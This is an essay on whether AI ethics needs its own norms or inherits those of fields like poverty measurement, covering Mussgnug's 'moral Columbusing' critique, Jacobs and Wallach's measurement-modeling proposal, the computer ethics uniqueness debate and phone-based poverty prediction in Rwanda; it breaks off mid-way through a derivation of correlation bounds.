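# Does AI need its own ethics, or does it inherit the norms of social measurement?

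## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people build and use AI systems. Many of these systems estimate things that economists, statisticians, psychologists and teachers were estimating long before, such as how poor a household is, how ill a patient is, how able a pupil is, or what the public thinks. Those occupations have their own norms about how to treat people and how to measure them properly. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree over whether AI needs new norms or comes under the ones that already govern the work it takes over.

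In an invented but ordinary case, a ministry can afford a monthly grant for 1,000 of the 5,000 households in a district and wants to reach the poorest 1,000. Interviewing everyone would cost too much, so the ministry interviews 500 households, works out a poverty score for each, and hires a firm to train a machine learning model (a program that picks up statistical patterns from examples). The model then predicts the scores of the other 4,500 from tax and electricity records.

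A member of the ministry's ethics board might ask about the ethics of AI here. This leads to questions about whether people agreed to this use of their records, whether the model ranks an ethnic minority unfairly, whether anyone can explain a given ranking, and who is responsible for mistakes. A poverty economist given the same file would more likely ask whether this is a sound measurement of poverty. She would want to know what the interviewers counted as poverty (such as low spending, few possessions or hunger), whether anyone went back to a sample of households to check the predictions, how big the errors are among the very poorest, and whether the ministry published those errors. The two sets of questions overlap a little, but the ministry would consult different experts and different literature to answer them.

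The board member's question reflects what one can call the new-domain view, that AI is a distinct field of moral inquiry and needs its own norms. The economist's question reflects the inheritance view, that the norms of a field bind any AI application in that field from the start. Mussgnug (2025) defends the inheritance view in *Technology as uncharted territory*, and his main point is about who owes whom a justification. If the ministry's model is a new element within poverty measurement, the firm must already meet the standards of poverty measurement and explain any departure from them. If the model belongs to a separate realm of AI, somebody must first argue that those standards apply, and until then a developer can treat them as optional.

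Mussgnug's presumption in favour of established norms, which he takes from Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy, can be overridden by good reasons. He also limits his claim to the kinds of system in use today, and allows that an autonomous machine with general human-level intelligence might arguably require rethinking morality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* covers machine consciousness and the moral status of machines, for which no existing practice of measurement has rules. So the inheritance view is most plausible where AI does a job that people already did. Few people explicitly argue that AI is a new domain that needs its own ethics. Mussgnug mostly infers that view from the way others frame their work, and a framing is easier to dispute than a stated thesis.

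### Rules of method with moral weight

Consent and fairness are moral norms, which concern what people owe each other. Validation (checking a measurement against independent evidence) and the disclosure of limits are methodological norms, which concern whether a result deserves belief. An astronomer who skips validation may waste telescope time and a colleague's year, but if the ministry skips it, poor households can miss out on grants. If 300 of the 1,000 grants go to households outside the poorest thousand, 300 households inside it get nothing, however scrupulously the ministry asked for consent. Nobody will know about those 300 households without fresh interviews to compare with the predictions, so the duty to validate is, in effect, a duty to them.

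A less obvious reason is that choosing a measure of poverty is partly a moral choice. A family with a brick house and a breadwinner who lost her job last month is poor if the ministry measures spending and comfortable if it measures possessions, and no amount of data can settle which measure is right. According to Mussgnug, development researchers know this and expect one another to state the purpose of a poverty metric, flag its limitations and involve the people it affects, though he admits that they don't always do so. He argues that machine learning developers often neglect to separate the concept of poverty from the figure used to measure it. When the two are treated as the same thing, people can no longer argue about what poverty means.

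The terms for distinguishing them come from the social sciences, and physical fitness can illustrate them. Fitness is a *construct*, something we want to measure but cannot observe directly. To measure it, we choose an *operationalization*, an observable quantity or procedure that stands for the construct, such as the number of seconds a person takes to climb to the fifth floor. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. A woman who takes 62, 61 and 63 seconds on three mornings has a reliable stair time. *Construct validity* is how far a measurement captures the construct it is meant to capture. A strong swimmer with a bad knee may take 95 seconds every morning, in which case his stair time is as reliable as hers but wrongly classes him as unfit.

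A reliable measurement can therefore be a bad one, and its consistency makes the fault harder to notice. In the ministry's case, poverty is the construct and the interviewers' score is the operationalization. The model is a further step removed from poverty, because it learns to reproduce that score, which serves as its *reference measurement*. If the firm reports that the model's predictions match the score very closely, the ministry learns that the model imitates the survey well, but not whether the survey captured poverty. Some computer scientists have proposed bringing this way of thinking from social measurement into AI. Mussgnug suspects the proposal of "moral Columbusing", or presenting as a discovery for AI what people in the fields where it is used have long known.

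### The same quarrel over computers

Philosophers had a version of this argument decades earlier. Donn Parker of SRI International, a research institute in California, began examining computer crime and misconduct in the mid-1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* quotes his impression that "when people entered the computer center they left their ethics at the door." On that description, the programmers already had sound ethics but did not apply them to their work with computers.

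The philosopher James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), made the case for treating computer ethics as a field of its own. He argued that computers are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to carry out any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical steps. So computers spread into nearly everything and give people new choices. Often no policy covers those choices, or the existing one seems inadequate. Moor called this a policy vacuum. It tends to come with a conceptual muddle, which makes a policy harder to write. Moor's example was the protection of software. A program might be seen as the expression of an idea, which copyright would traditionally cover, as a process, which would call for a patent, or as something closer to a bare idea that nobody can own. Lawyers cannot say which rule applies until they settle what a program is.

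For Moor, a basic problem of computer ethics had to involve the technology essentially and leave people unsure what to do, or even how to understand the situation. A burglar who steals office equipment, including computers, poses no problem for computer ethics, because this is ordinary theft and everyone knows the rule.

Donald Gotterbarn's 1991 reply, which Mussgnug quotes, criticized looser ways of classifying problems as computer ethics. Gotterbarn wrote that if a story belongs to computer ethics merely because a computer appears in it, then a robbery he commits with a scalpel is "a problem of medical ethics". The comparison works very well against collections of computer scandals, but it mostly doesn't apply to Moor, who had excluded the stolen computer from computer ethics six years earlier. Still, anyone who classifies a problem as computer ethics has to show that the computing matters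 to it.

Moor's test gives a mixed result for the ministry's scheme. The technology is essential, since no clerk could rank 4,500 households from their electricity records. Whether there is a vacuum depends on the part of the scheme. Poverty researchers have settled practices for validating a measure and disclosing its limits, so there is no vacuum there. Whether a state may infer a family's poverty from its electricity use is less settled, and Moor may be right about that part. He also made a good point about what he called invisible programming values. A programmer must decide many things that the specification leaves open, and users seldom see those decisions. For example, American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, sometimes suggested the company's own flights when better ones were available. A family turned down under the scheme can't see what the firm decided either. But few families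 ever saw the formula behind an older poverty index, and transparency about such choices was already a norm of poverty measurement.

Much of the later dispute was over the word "unique". Walter Maner, who recalls in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* that in 1976 he could hardly convince anyone that "computer ethics" was more than an oxymoron, argued that the field needed a unique domain to endure. Deborah Johnson offered a compromise in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (1999), describing the problems as new species of traditional moral issues such as privacy, harm and responsibility, with a new twist. Moor had already answered an earlier version of her formula in a 1996 lecture, *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*. "The novelty of the species sometimes infects the genus!" he wrote, and copyright was a good example. Early in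 the twentieth century an attempt to copyright piano rolls failed because people could not read them. In the 1960s programmers began to submit printouts of their code for protection, though they wanted to protect the version inside the machine. The law expanded to cover machine-readable programs and then programs on chips, and in the process the meaning of copyright itself changed.

Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, sort the debate into five positions. They put the "no resolution" approach at the bottom, which holds that computer ethics has no foundation. Parker had put scenarios to a vote, found that opinions varied and concluded that there was no such subject. Floridi and Sanders compare this to polling the supporters before a cricket match and deducing that neither side will win. Gotterbarn represents the professional approach, which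 treats computer ethics as the ethics of people who work with computers. Floridi and Sanders credit it with codes of conduct and certification, but think it too narrow because privacy and security affect everybody, not just programmers. Maner takes the radical approach, which holds that computer ethics has unique topics and so must be a unique discipline. They object that none of his examples is uncontroversially unique, and that a unique topic would not by itself need a unique discipline, since medical ethics handles abortion with adapted versions of older theories. They call Johnson's approach conservative because it assumes that standard moral theories can cope, but it does not specify which of them to use.

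Their own candidate, the innovative approach, is much stranger. It extends environmental ethics to give every "information object" some minimal moral claim, and it treats entropy, roughly the degradation of information, as an evil. They concede that it is not immediately useful for specific problems, so it would be little help to a ministry deciding how to award a thousand grants.

Moor's side showed that a technology can unsettle the categories people would use to judge it. The sceptics showed that the use of a computer doesn't establish which ethics applies, and nobody gave them an indisputable example of a moral problem unique to computing. But the theorists in the debate that Floridi and Sanders describe mostly asked whether general moral theories such as utilitarianism could cover computing, and paid little attention to the working rules of the fields where people used the computers.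 Gotterbarn's scalpel example suggested looking to those rules, but his own proposal would bind the ministry's contractors to the software profession's code and leave the code of poverty measurement as it was. Mussgnug worries that a professional identity built around shared technique could even draw developers further away from the fields they serve.

### General principles for AI

The clearest product of the new-domain view is the list of AI principles. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) collected 200 sets of guidelines and policies from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups in 37 countries. They identified 17 principles, with transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and reliability among the most common. Of the 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. The sample leans towards Europe and North America,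 partly because the team could read only five languages, so the totals are a rough guide to the world's output.

There is less agreement among the documents than the count suggests. In one, fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for all, and in another it means that AI systems do no unjust harm. In the terms set out above, the drafters use the same name for different constructs. The documents also give developers little practical guidance. Corrêa and colleagues found practical tools in 2% of them and guidelines without legal force in 98%. The ministry's firm could sign nearly any of these lists in good faith and still never send an interviewer back to check a prediction. "Reliability" comes closest to requiring that check, but applying it takes knowledge of what makes a poverty measure reliable, which the economists have.

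Emanuele Ratti would dispute that such lists belong to the new-domain view. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, a draft from August 2025, he argues that they apply general moral commitments to AI rather than inventing new ones. Their drafters borrowed from biomedical ethics, whose best-known principles are said to rest on a common morality that governs all human conduct, including building AI. Only explainability looks specific to AI, and he thinks it reduces to older ideas such as justice and respect for autonomy. He seems right about the content of the principles, but this doesn't help the ministry much, because common morality is too general to settle how many households to revisit.

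Interest in writing such lists had faded by 2025. Mussgnug reports a sharp decline after the 2018 peak, as scandals continued despite the guidelines, and says that many ethicists now regard high-level principles as insufficient at best. Ratti finds that principles still dominate the part of AI ethics that judges systems against existing moral commitments. Governments have turned to putting the principles into practice. *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles* describes a shift after 2020 towards detailed implementation guidelines and consistency with other laws. Legislators have not settled the underlying dispute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for AI across sectors, while the British framework of the same year bases its rules on the setting in which people use the technology.

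## The proposal to bring measurement methods into machine learning, and the objection to it

The ministry can't check a poverty score using only general principles such as "reliability", but social scientists have methods for doing so. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research proposed that computer scientists adopt these methods. They wrote for FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing, where researchers had traced unfair results to many causes, such as biased training data or too little data about some groups. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of these harms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization, which developers overlook because they treat the two as the same thing.

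### What a single figure assumes

Any such score depends on two sets of assumptions, even if no one writes them down. A *measurement model* is a statistical account of how the construct relates to things people can observe, such as how social standing relates to income. A *measurement error model* is an account of how the recorded figures relate to the true ones, such as how the income on file relates to what the person earned.

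Jacobs and Wallach start with a person's height. If *h* is the true height and *ĥₙ* is the *n*th reading, then

*ĥₙ = h + εₙ*

where *εₙ* is the error in that reading. With a decent ruler it is reasonable to assume that the errors scatter evenly around zero, and then the average of many readings closes in on the true height. The assumption fails for heights on dating sites. Toma and colleagues, whom Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that both men and women overstate their height there, and that men do so more often and by more. A man of 175 cm who writes 180 on ten sites has an average of 180. Collecting more profiles doesn't help, and any comparison of men with women comes out wrong as well.

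Socioeconomic status, meaning a person's social and economic position relative to others, is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. The simplest approach is to use income. The analyst assumes that status (*s*) equals true income (*i*) and that true income equals recorded income (*î*), and so treats recorded income as the person's status (*s = î*).

The measurement model is the equation *s = i*, which sets status (*s*) equal to income (*i*). It understates the status of an artist with a fortune but hardly any income. It also assumes that each extra pound adds the same amount of status. Jacobs and Wallach mention *i = 4s²* as another possible link. Payroll records are compatible with either formula, but a person on £40,000 has four times the status of a person on £10,000 under the first and only twice the status under the second.

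The equation *î = i* is the measurement error model. A bad measurement error model cost claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, a lot of money. Human Rights Watch reported that the system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in the one-month period that started when the person submitted the claim. Suppose someone earns £1,000 a month and is paid on 30 March and 29 April. A period from 30 March to 29 April contains both paydays, so the system calculates her monthly income as £2,000 and she gets less benefit in May. If she had claimed a day earlier or later, the period would have contained one payday and the figure would have been correct.

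According to Jacobs and Wallach, the developers might have anticipated this if they had checked that a claimant's income came out the same whatever the starting date. This is an ordinary test of reliability. A richer theory of social status would not have helped this claimant, and perfect payroll records would not help anyone classify the artist.

### Seven kinds of validity

Reliability checks alone can expose some bad measures. Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a model that estimated teachers' effectiveness from changes in their pupils' test scores. He is unlikely to have improved that much. But a consistent result can also be wrong, as with the swimmer with the bad knee, so social scientists test validity too. Jacobs and Wallach combined traditions from political science, education and psychology into seven kinds of construct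 validity. The right-hand column shows how well income measures socioeconomic status, based mostly on their reasoning rather than new data.

| Kind of validity | Question | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly. A chief executive scores above a barista. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No. It omits wealth, education and occupation. |
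| Convergent | Does it agree with measures of the same construct that researchers have already validated? | Partly. Broader measures include income, but also much else. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | A perfect match with gender, for example, would be a bad sign. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that played no part in making it? | Somewhat. It gives a rough idea of what the richest and poorest people buy. |
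| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what researchers expect of the construct? | Mostly. People on low incomes tend to have worse health, though rich students are an exception. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Some Universal Credit claimants received much less than their entitlement. |

Predictive validity is easy to confuse with what machine learning developers usually test, which is how well a model predicts data held back from training. The ministry's firm might train its model on 400 of the 500 interviewed households and check whether it gets the other 100 scores right. Success would show that the model can reproduce the interviewers' scores. To test predictive validity, the firm would have to compare the scores with something measured separately, such as whether the children in low-scoring households are underweight.

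Convergent validity can also mislead, because a new measure and an old one may agree by being wrong in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of tools that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Several of them count arrests in place of crimes, so their scores would probably agree with one another, and a court might take this as evidence that the scores are accurate.

Consequential validity comes from the work of Samuel Messick, an American psychologist who studied testing. To assess it, an analyst must ask "What world do we wish to live in?" Jacobs and Wallach include it because measures change how people think about the thing measured, and because a measure that is harmless in one setting can do harm in another. A kitchen fitter can measure a customer's standing height correctly and still build a worktop that a wheelchair user can't use. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity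 is always a matter of degree.

Their case rests on hindsight. They went back to known scandals, including an American health care system that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for it, and explained which check would have revealed the problem. They gave no example of developers using the list before release to catch an unknown fault. The Universal Credit example is still convincing because the check is so easy to do. For a construct such as patient benefit or teaching quality, it is less certain that a team under pressure would have recognized the problem in time.

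### The objection

Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, agrees that these methods would improve on current practice. A philosopher at Stanford who used to work in AI himself, he objects to presenting them as an import. The argument, which he had already sketched in his 2025 paper, runs as follows:

1. Anyone who proposes to carry validation from the social sciences over to AI presents AI as a separate field that does not yet have it.
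2. In a separate field, developers can easily regard the norms of poverty research or teaching as optional.
3. Many of the harms arise in the first place because developers work outside those norms.
4. So the proposal, whatever good it does, also supports the separation that causes the harms.

Mussgnug put this more sharply in the working paper of January 2025. He wrote that ethicists who translate norms in this way "might be accused of moral Columbusing", which he explained as "discovering anew norms that have long been cultivated" in the fields that use AI. Later in the paper he included his own profession in the criticism, describing a "philosophical Columbusing" that boosts "our publication statistics".

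The word began as internet slang. Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, traces it to a January 2013 Urban Dictionary entry and credits a June 2014 CollegeHumor sketch with making it widely known. The word mocks people, usually white people, who claim to have discovered something that others have had all along. Wordnik's *Word Buzz Wednesday* (2014) illustrates it with someone who announces an incredible new dish called ramen. Jezebel's *Notable Moments in White People Taking Credit For Discovering Things (Columbusing)* adds that the discoverer erases the thing's true origins and probably doesn't compensate the originators.

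The phrase "moral Columbusing" comes from the working paper, so anyone quoting it should cite that version. The version in *Philosophy & Technology* (volume 38, article 106, 2025) has a new subtitle, which refers to integrative AI ethics instead of contextual integrity. In its abstract, Mussgnug dropped the sentence about Nissenbaum's framework, added regulations to the list of things that AI developers disregard, and mentioned AI agents. Neither abstract contains the word "Columbusing". The 2026 article makes the case against Jacobs and Wallach at greater length, also without the word.

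### Credit and obligation

"Columbusing" is a poor name for Mussgnug's complaint. The word is mainly about failing to credit a source, which is a different fault from treating the source's norms as optional, and Jacobs and Wallach do credit their sources. They name the quantitative social sciences in the first sentence of their abstract and cite earlier work throughout. In a footnote they admit that social scientists may wonder why they wrote the paper, and they describe it as a "bridge" to people who have never heard of these methods. Mussgnug doesn't really dispute any of this. He says in a footnote that he is criticizing the framing of their argument and not the substance, "which I am very sympathetic to".

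The complaint about obligation is harder to dismiss. Jacobs and Wallach "propose" measurement modeling as a framework and recommend it mainly as a way to help developers anticipate harm. They don't say that the standards of social measurement already applied to people who build a benefits system. But they do write that assumptions "must be made explicit and tested before the resulting measurements are used", and that everyone who develops or deploys such systems should know the methods, so it is hard to read them as treating validation as optional.

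A programmer can also be bound by a norm without knowing about it. If he has never heard of construct validity, he can't test for it, whichever profession's norms apply to him. Somebody has to explain it in terms he understands, and that explanation will look a lot like translation. The same person could tell him that he was obliged to test for it all along. Jacobs and Wallach could have said this without changing anything else in their paper, which suggests that the two views are less opposed here than Mussgnug's paradox implies.

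He might have made a better case by examining the details of what they borrowed. A toolkit for computing in general can lack a check that a particular field needs. Jacobs and Wallach leave out inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different people agree when they assess the same case, because they consider it less relevant to quantitative methods. But the ministry's poverty scores come from interviewers. If two interviewers would score the same household differently, the model is trained on inconsistent scores, and the ministry needs to know how inconsistent they are. An experienced survey researcher would probably ask about this before asking about the model.

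Mussgnug's argument also faces a difficulty, because social scientists don't share one list of kinds of validity. Some disciplines treat content validity as part of construct validity and others treat it as separate, so Jacobs and Wallach had to do new work to combine the different accounts. A developer who wants to inherit the norms must first find out which field's norms apply. If a school district buys software that uses pupils' test results to decide which teachers to dismiss, the standards of educational testing seem to apply, but so do those for assessing employees, and the two professions may require different evidence. Mussgnug accepts that validation has developed differently across the social sciences and would need some adjustment for AI, but he says little about what happens when the standards of several fields apply to the same system.

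### Whether the framing changes what developers do

Researchers could test the claim that developers treat imported norms as optional. They might give two groups of developers the same validation checklist, describe it to one group as a useful method from the social sciences and to the other as an existing duty of the field they are working in, and count how many in each group complete it. Mussgnug cites no such study and writes only that developers "might easily" see the norms as optional.

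As evidence, he cites limited compliance with the methods and ethical frameworks that AI has imported so far, and refers to critics of AI principles such as Luke Munn. Those critics were writing mainly about high-level principles, which have little in common with a procedure such as checking a benefit calculation for different starting dates. Developers may also ignore a principle because it is vague, because nobody penalizes them, or because they lack time. Ratti considers criticisms such as Munn's unfair because he sees such principles as part of a community effort to bring AI and ethics closer together.

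Mussgnug's account of what happens to a method after AI developers adopt it is more informative. He argues that developers adopt a method partly to make their field look legitimate, then reduce it to narrow technical requirements and apply it without the theory and professional practice that used to support it. In educational software, for example, validation has often shrunk to its statistical parts. The table of validities shows why. An engineer with the right data can calculate a correlation for convergent validity in an afternoon, but can't calculate an answer to the question of what world we wish to live in.

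Something similar has happened to contextual integrity, the privacy framework that Mussgnug himself builds on. Applying the full framework means checking both whether a flow of information breaks an established norm and whether that norm is legitimate. *Position* (2025) reviewed language model studies that claim to use the framework and found that none assessed legitimacy properly. Three left it out deliberately, one considered only a set of private data types, and four took laws, policies or crowdsourced preferences as the truth about which norms are legitimate. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (October 2026) describes a similar practice, in which researchers build in fixed norms from legal codes, surveys or their own judgment.

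This is good evidence that computer scientists borrow superficially, but it doesn't show that the framing causes this. The October paper points to a simpler explanation, that the framework is hard to apply. Laws don't always match the norms people live by, and asking individuals what they prefer can miss the collective side of privacy. A developer who felt at home in medicine or teaching would have the same difficulty.

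Classification does matter where legal duties depend on it. Mussgnug describes mental health chatbots whose makers promise something comparable to therapy while sharing users' data for purposes such as targeted advertising. Even Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit support service, shared user data with its for-profit spin-off. A therapist who passed on a patient's confidences would be in serious trouble, but American authorities do not enforce the health privacy law HIPAA against these systems. So whether an app counts as health care or as technology matters a great deal to the patient. But the people who make and enforce the law decide that, and ethicists would not change the decision by dropping the word "translation".

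Universal Credit poses another problem for the objection, because the mistake occurred inside an established practice. Adding up a month's wages takes no machine learning, and governments were assessing incomes for benefits long before AI ethics became a concern. Mussgnug does not claim that established practices always follow their norms, but cases like this one suggest that separation from a field is only one cause of bad measurement, and perhaps not the main one.

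### Integrative AI ethics

Mussgnug instead proposes integrative AI ethics, in which people treat AI applications as elements "within rather than to" fields such as health care and education. Nissenbaum devised her framework for privacy norms, and Mussgnug wants the presumption in favour of a field's norms to also cover its methods, professional virtues and standards of excellence.

One of his examples is psychiatric diagnosis. Before psychiatrists diagnose a patient, they work through the other conditions that could explain the symptoms and consider how the label might affect the patient. Some developers have proposed screening for depression from tone of voice or facial expression. Under an integrative approach, a company selling such a product could not dismiss the psychiatrists' rules as applying only to psychiatrists, and would have to fit the product into their process or show that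 its own procedure serves patients better.

The proposal leaves room for questions about the technology itself, such as how to explain an opaque model, and for some rules that apply across fields. Mussgnug defends it against two worries. The first is that it is too conservative, and the force of this worry depends a good deal on whether the old norms deserve trust. The second is that a model built for every field belongs to none. He replies that developers must respect the norms of each field in which people use the model, and admits that this is "a tall order".

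Another worry is that the approach is merely descriptive, so that ethicists would only report what practitioners do. Mussgnug answers that they can still take strong positions, drawing more on a profession's accumulated experience and less on the inventions of philosophers. This works when the profession agrees. Poverty researchers agree that a measure needs validating, so an ethicist can insist that the ministry's firm validate its measure. But they do not all agree on whether to measure spending or possessions, and on that question the ethicist has to argue for an answer, as ethicists traditionally have.

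A new label may also seem unnecessary, since AI developers are already working more closely with other professions. Many now collaborate with specialists over long periods, and universities offer degrees that combine AI with subjects such as bioscience and economics. Mussgnug replies that the idea of a separate ethics for AI will keep returning because it is convenient. It lets a developer build a medical system one day and advise on an accounting system the next without learning the rules of either profession, and it lets an ethicist advise on both without special knowledge of medicine or accounting. This convenience explains how the idea could have so much influence while few people defend it openly.

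Philosophers have divided the subject in a similar way. Philosophers of science tend to discuss whether AI gives reliable results, while moral philosophers tend to discuss whether it is fair. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor (2026) point out this division in *Responsible AI for Research* and consider the two questions inseparable, because unreliable results lead to harmful decisions.

### Three responses

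In the 2026 article, Mussgnug sets out three responses to his paradox: deny that applied AI is a discipline, try to reform it, or accept it and improve how it borrows from other fields. He declines to choose between them.

The denial relies on a distinction between AI as a task and AI as a tool. As a task, AI is the project of understanding and building machine intelligence, which John McCarthy and his colleagues set out in their 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. That project has become a discipline. As a tool, AI is something people use to get other work done. An economist who simulates a market on a computer is doing economics, not computer science. In the same way, Mussgnug suggests, someone who trains an existing kind of model on new data is working in the field that the data concern, while someone who invents a new kind of model is doing AI research. If so, Jacobs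 and Wallach were not bringing methods from one discipline into another, and their paper is an example of what Mussgnug calls pseudo-interdisciplinarity.

The distinction is easy to apply to the ministry's firm, which takes a standard model and trains it on 500 interviews about poverty, so it is measuring poverty. But the engineers can know which field their work belongs to without having any training in it. The distinction is also harder to apply to a company that trains a model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

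The case for reform starts from the idea that applied AI may be a discipline in practice, because of how its members organize their research and see themselves. Mussgnug draws on the historian Timothy Lenoir, who argued that disciplines grow out of political, social and economic struggles rather than a natural division of subjects. People can therefore change them. Mussgnug also uses the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary work" for what members of a field do to distinguish it from others. Adopting validation superficially can be boundary work, because it makes applied AI look like a proper discipline with its own methods.

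A company in a hurry to sell a product also has a financial interest in not learning the rules of each profession it sells to. Mussgnug cites figures that industry developed 96% of the largest AI models in 2020, that 70% of PhD students were going into industry by then, and that companies' hiring of AI faculty had increased eightfold since 2006. These figures rather weaken his emphasis on framing. If companies neglect the norms because it is profitable, more careful wording in academic papers won't affect them much.

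He thinks denial and reform both lead to the advice to stop describing this kind of work as translation between disciplines. But in a footnote he also mentions more practical reforms, such as encouraging researchers to publish applied AI in the journals of the relevant field and giving that field's experts more technical training. These look more promising than the change of wording, because developers are more likely to treat a norm as binding when someone who knows it can turn their work down. For example, a referee at a journal of development economics can reject a poverty measure that nobody has validated, and the ministry can refuse to pay for one.

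The remaining response is to accept applied AI as a discipline because it lets developers share what they learn across fields and write common rules for problems that come from the technology, such as opacity. Applied AI would then need to borrow more thoughtfully from other disciplines. Mussgnug uses a distinction from research on interdisciplinarity between methodological borrowing, in which people take over a technique to improve their results, and theoretical borrowing, which can also change how they think about the problem. He classes work like Jacobs and Wallach's as methodological and calls it "somewhat opportunistic".

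Mussgnug's criticism seems unfair to Jacobs and Wallach. They ask developers to state which understanding of a construct they are using, to treat a dispute over its meaning as a dispute about values, and to consider how their measurements will affect people. Developers who followed that advice would have to rethink their whole job. Mussgnug's evidence of shrinkage is mostly about the people who adopted validation but left out the awkward parts, and his criticism fits them better than it fits the paper.

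### Opposing views

No one appears to have published a direct reply to Mussgnug, but some recent work suggests an opposing view. Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, argues that the ethics of AI and robots must move beyond analogies with human beings, and that we must understand these systems "on their own terms". She is concerned with moral agency and the relationships people form with machines, where a developer would find few established norms to inherit. Mussgnug is mostly concerned with systems that do a familiar job, so the two may disagree less than it seems.

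*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) presents a more direct challenge. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, it calls for new conceptual frameworks and engineering methods, "not merely an extension of existing ones". An agent can turn one instruction into actions across several services, so it may be hard to say in advance which context it is working in and which norms apply. The paper leaves open whether contextual integrity needs to be revised, supplemented or replaced.

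Suppose a woman asks an agent to arrange her sick leave, and it contacts her doctor, her employer and her insurer. Each already has rules about medical information, and Mussgnug would say that the agent's developers must respect all of those rules. But the rules mostly concern what each party may pass on to the others, and they may not cover an assistant that deals with all three and remembers everything it learns. The nearest precedent is perhaps a private secretary, who has well-known duties of discretion but does not work for millions of people at once.

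## Estimating poverty from phone records and satellite images

Some of Mussgnug's main evidence that AI developers neglect a field's norms comes from poverty measurement, which he examined in detail in 2022. Governments and aid agencies have used models like the ministry's to distribute money, and economists have tested several of them, so one can check how accurate his criticism is.

To build such a model, researchers start, like the ministry, with a survey of a sample of households as the reference measurement. They also need data that cover many more people, such as phone records or satellite images. A computer extracts *features* from these data, which are quantities such as how many calls a person makes or how brightly lit a village is at night. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until it turns the features into scores close to the survey's. The researchers then test the model on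 households held back from training. They often split the sample into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth and repeat until every part has been used for testing. If the results are good enough, they apply the model in places where no interviewer has been.

### Rwanda

An influential early example is *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On, 2015). The researchers had anonymized records of billions of calls and texts on Rwanda's largest phone network, and they interviewed 856 subscribers who agreed to let them link the answers to the records. A program generated several thousand features for each person, such as the timing of their calls, their contacts and their movements around the country, and a statistical procedure discarded those that didn't help predict wealth. The model's predictions correlated at 0.68 with the subscribers' scores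 on a wealth index, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The team then estimated the wealth of 1.5 million other subscribers and mapped it in areas with as few as 5 to 15 people.

The wealth index came from eight questions about whether the household had a refrigerator, radio, television, bicycle, motor scooter and electricity, how many people lived there, and how many children there were. None of the questions concerned food, debt or illness. The team chose them partly because the answers tracked a similar index from a longer national survey, and partly because people could answer them quickly over the phone. The index was the *first principal component* of the answers, meaning the weighted sum that varies most from one respondent to the next. The weights therefore come from patterns in the answers, and nobody has to decide how much each item matters to being poor.

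Blumenstock and colleagues checked their map against the 2010 Demographic and Health Survey, for which government interviewers had visited 12,792 households. The phone model's estimates of average wealth correlated with the survey averages at 0.92 across Rwanda's 30 districts and at 0.79 across clusters about the size of a village. The team acknowledged that large differences between urban and rural areas explained part of these correlations, and that nobody could directly verify the estimates for the smallest areas because no other data were detailed enough.

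However, the figure the team took from the government survey was also a composite wealth index of the same general kind, so the comparison shows only that phone records can reproduce such an index. They proposed aid as one use of the method but did not validate the index or discuss whether it was suitable for deciding who gets aid.

### Predictive reframing

Mussgnug calls this *predictive reframing*, which means turning the task of measuring a property into the task of predicting an existing measurement of it. "Prediction" is a natural term while a model is in development, because the model produces a score for a household and the researchers compare it with the score on file. But when the ministry uses the model in a village that nobody has surveyed, there is no score on file. Strictly, the model then predicts the score the village would have received in a survey, whereas the ministry wanted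 to know how poor the village is.

Setting out to predict an index rather than measure poverty makes the developers' job much easier. They can take the index as given and report a correlation, whereas people who measure poverty have to justify their choice of measure and consider what others will use it for. In the Rwandan study, the contents of the index appeared only in the supplementary material. Pokhriyal and Jacques, who combined phone records with environmental data in 2017, noted only briefly that "poverty" in their paper meant the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index.

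Developers nevertheless offer the results as solutions to the original problem. In *Predicting Poverty And Wealth From Mobile Phone Metadata*, a UW eScience Institute news item about the Rwandan study, Blumenstock explained the study's importance by saying that "quantitative, rigorous measurements are key" to decisions about welfare and aid. A model presented this way may, in Mussgnug's phrase, give good predictions but bad measurements.

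Mussgnug raises two objections to a division of labour in which developers check that the model reproduces the index and economists check that the index captures poverty. His practical objection is that developers seldom tell anyone that the economists' check is still needed, because favourable presentations attract funding and publicity. His objection in principle is that a model could pass both checks and still be a poor guide to poverty, because a close relationship between model and index and another between index and poverty do not guarantee a close one between model and poverty.

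### How two good correlations can make a bad one

Mussgnug doesn't put numbers on this, but the arithmetic is short. Let *r₁* be the correlation between the model and the index, and *r₂* the correlation between the index and poverty. The correlation between the model and poverty, *r₃*, can then lie anywhere in this range:

*r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) ≤ r₃ ≤ r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))*

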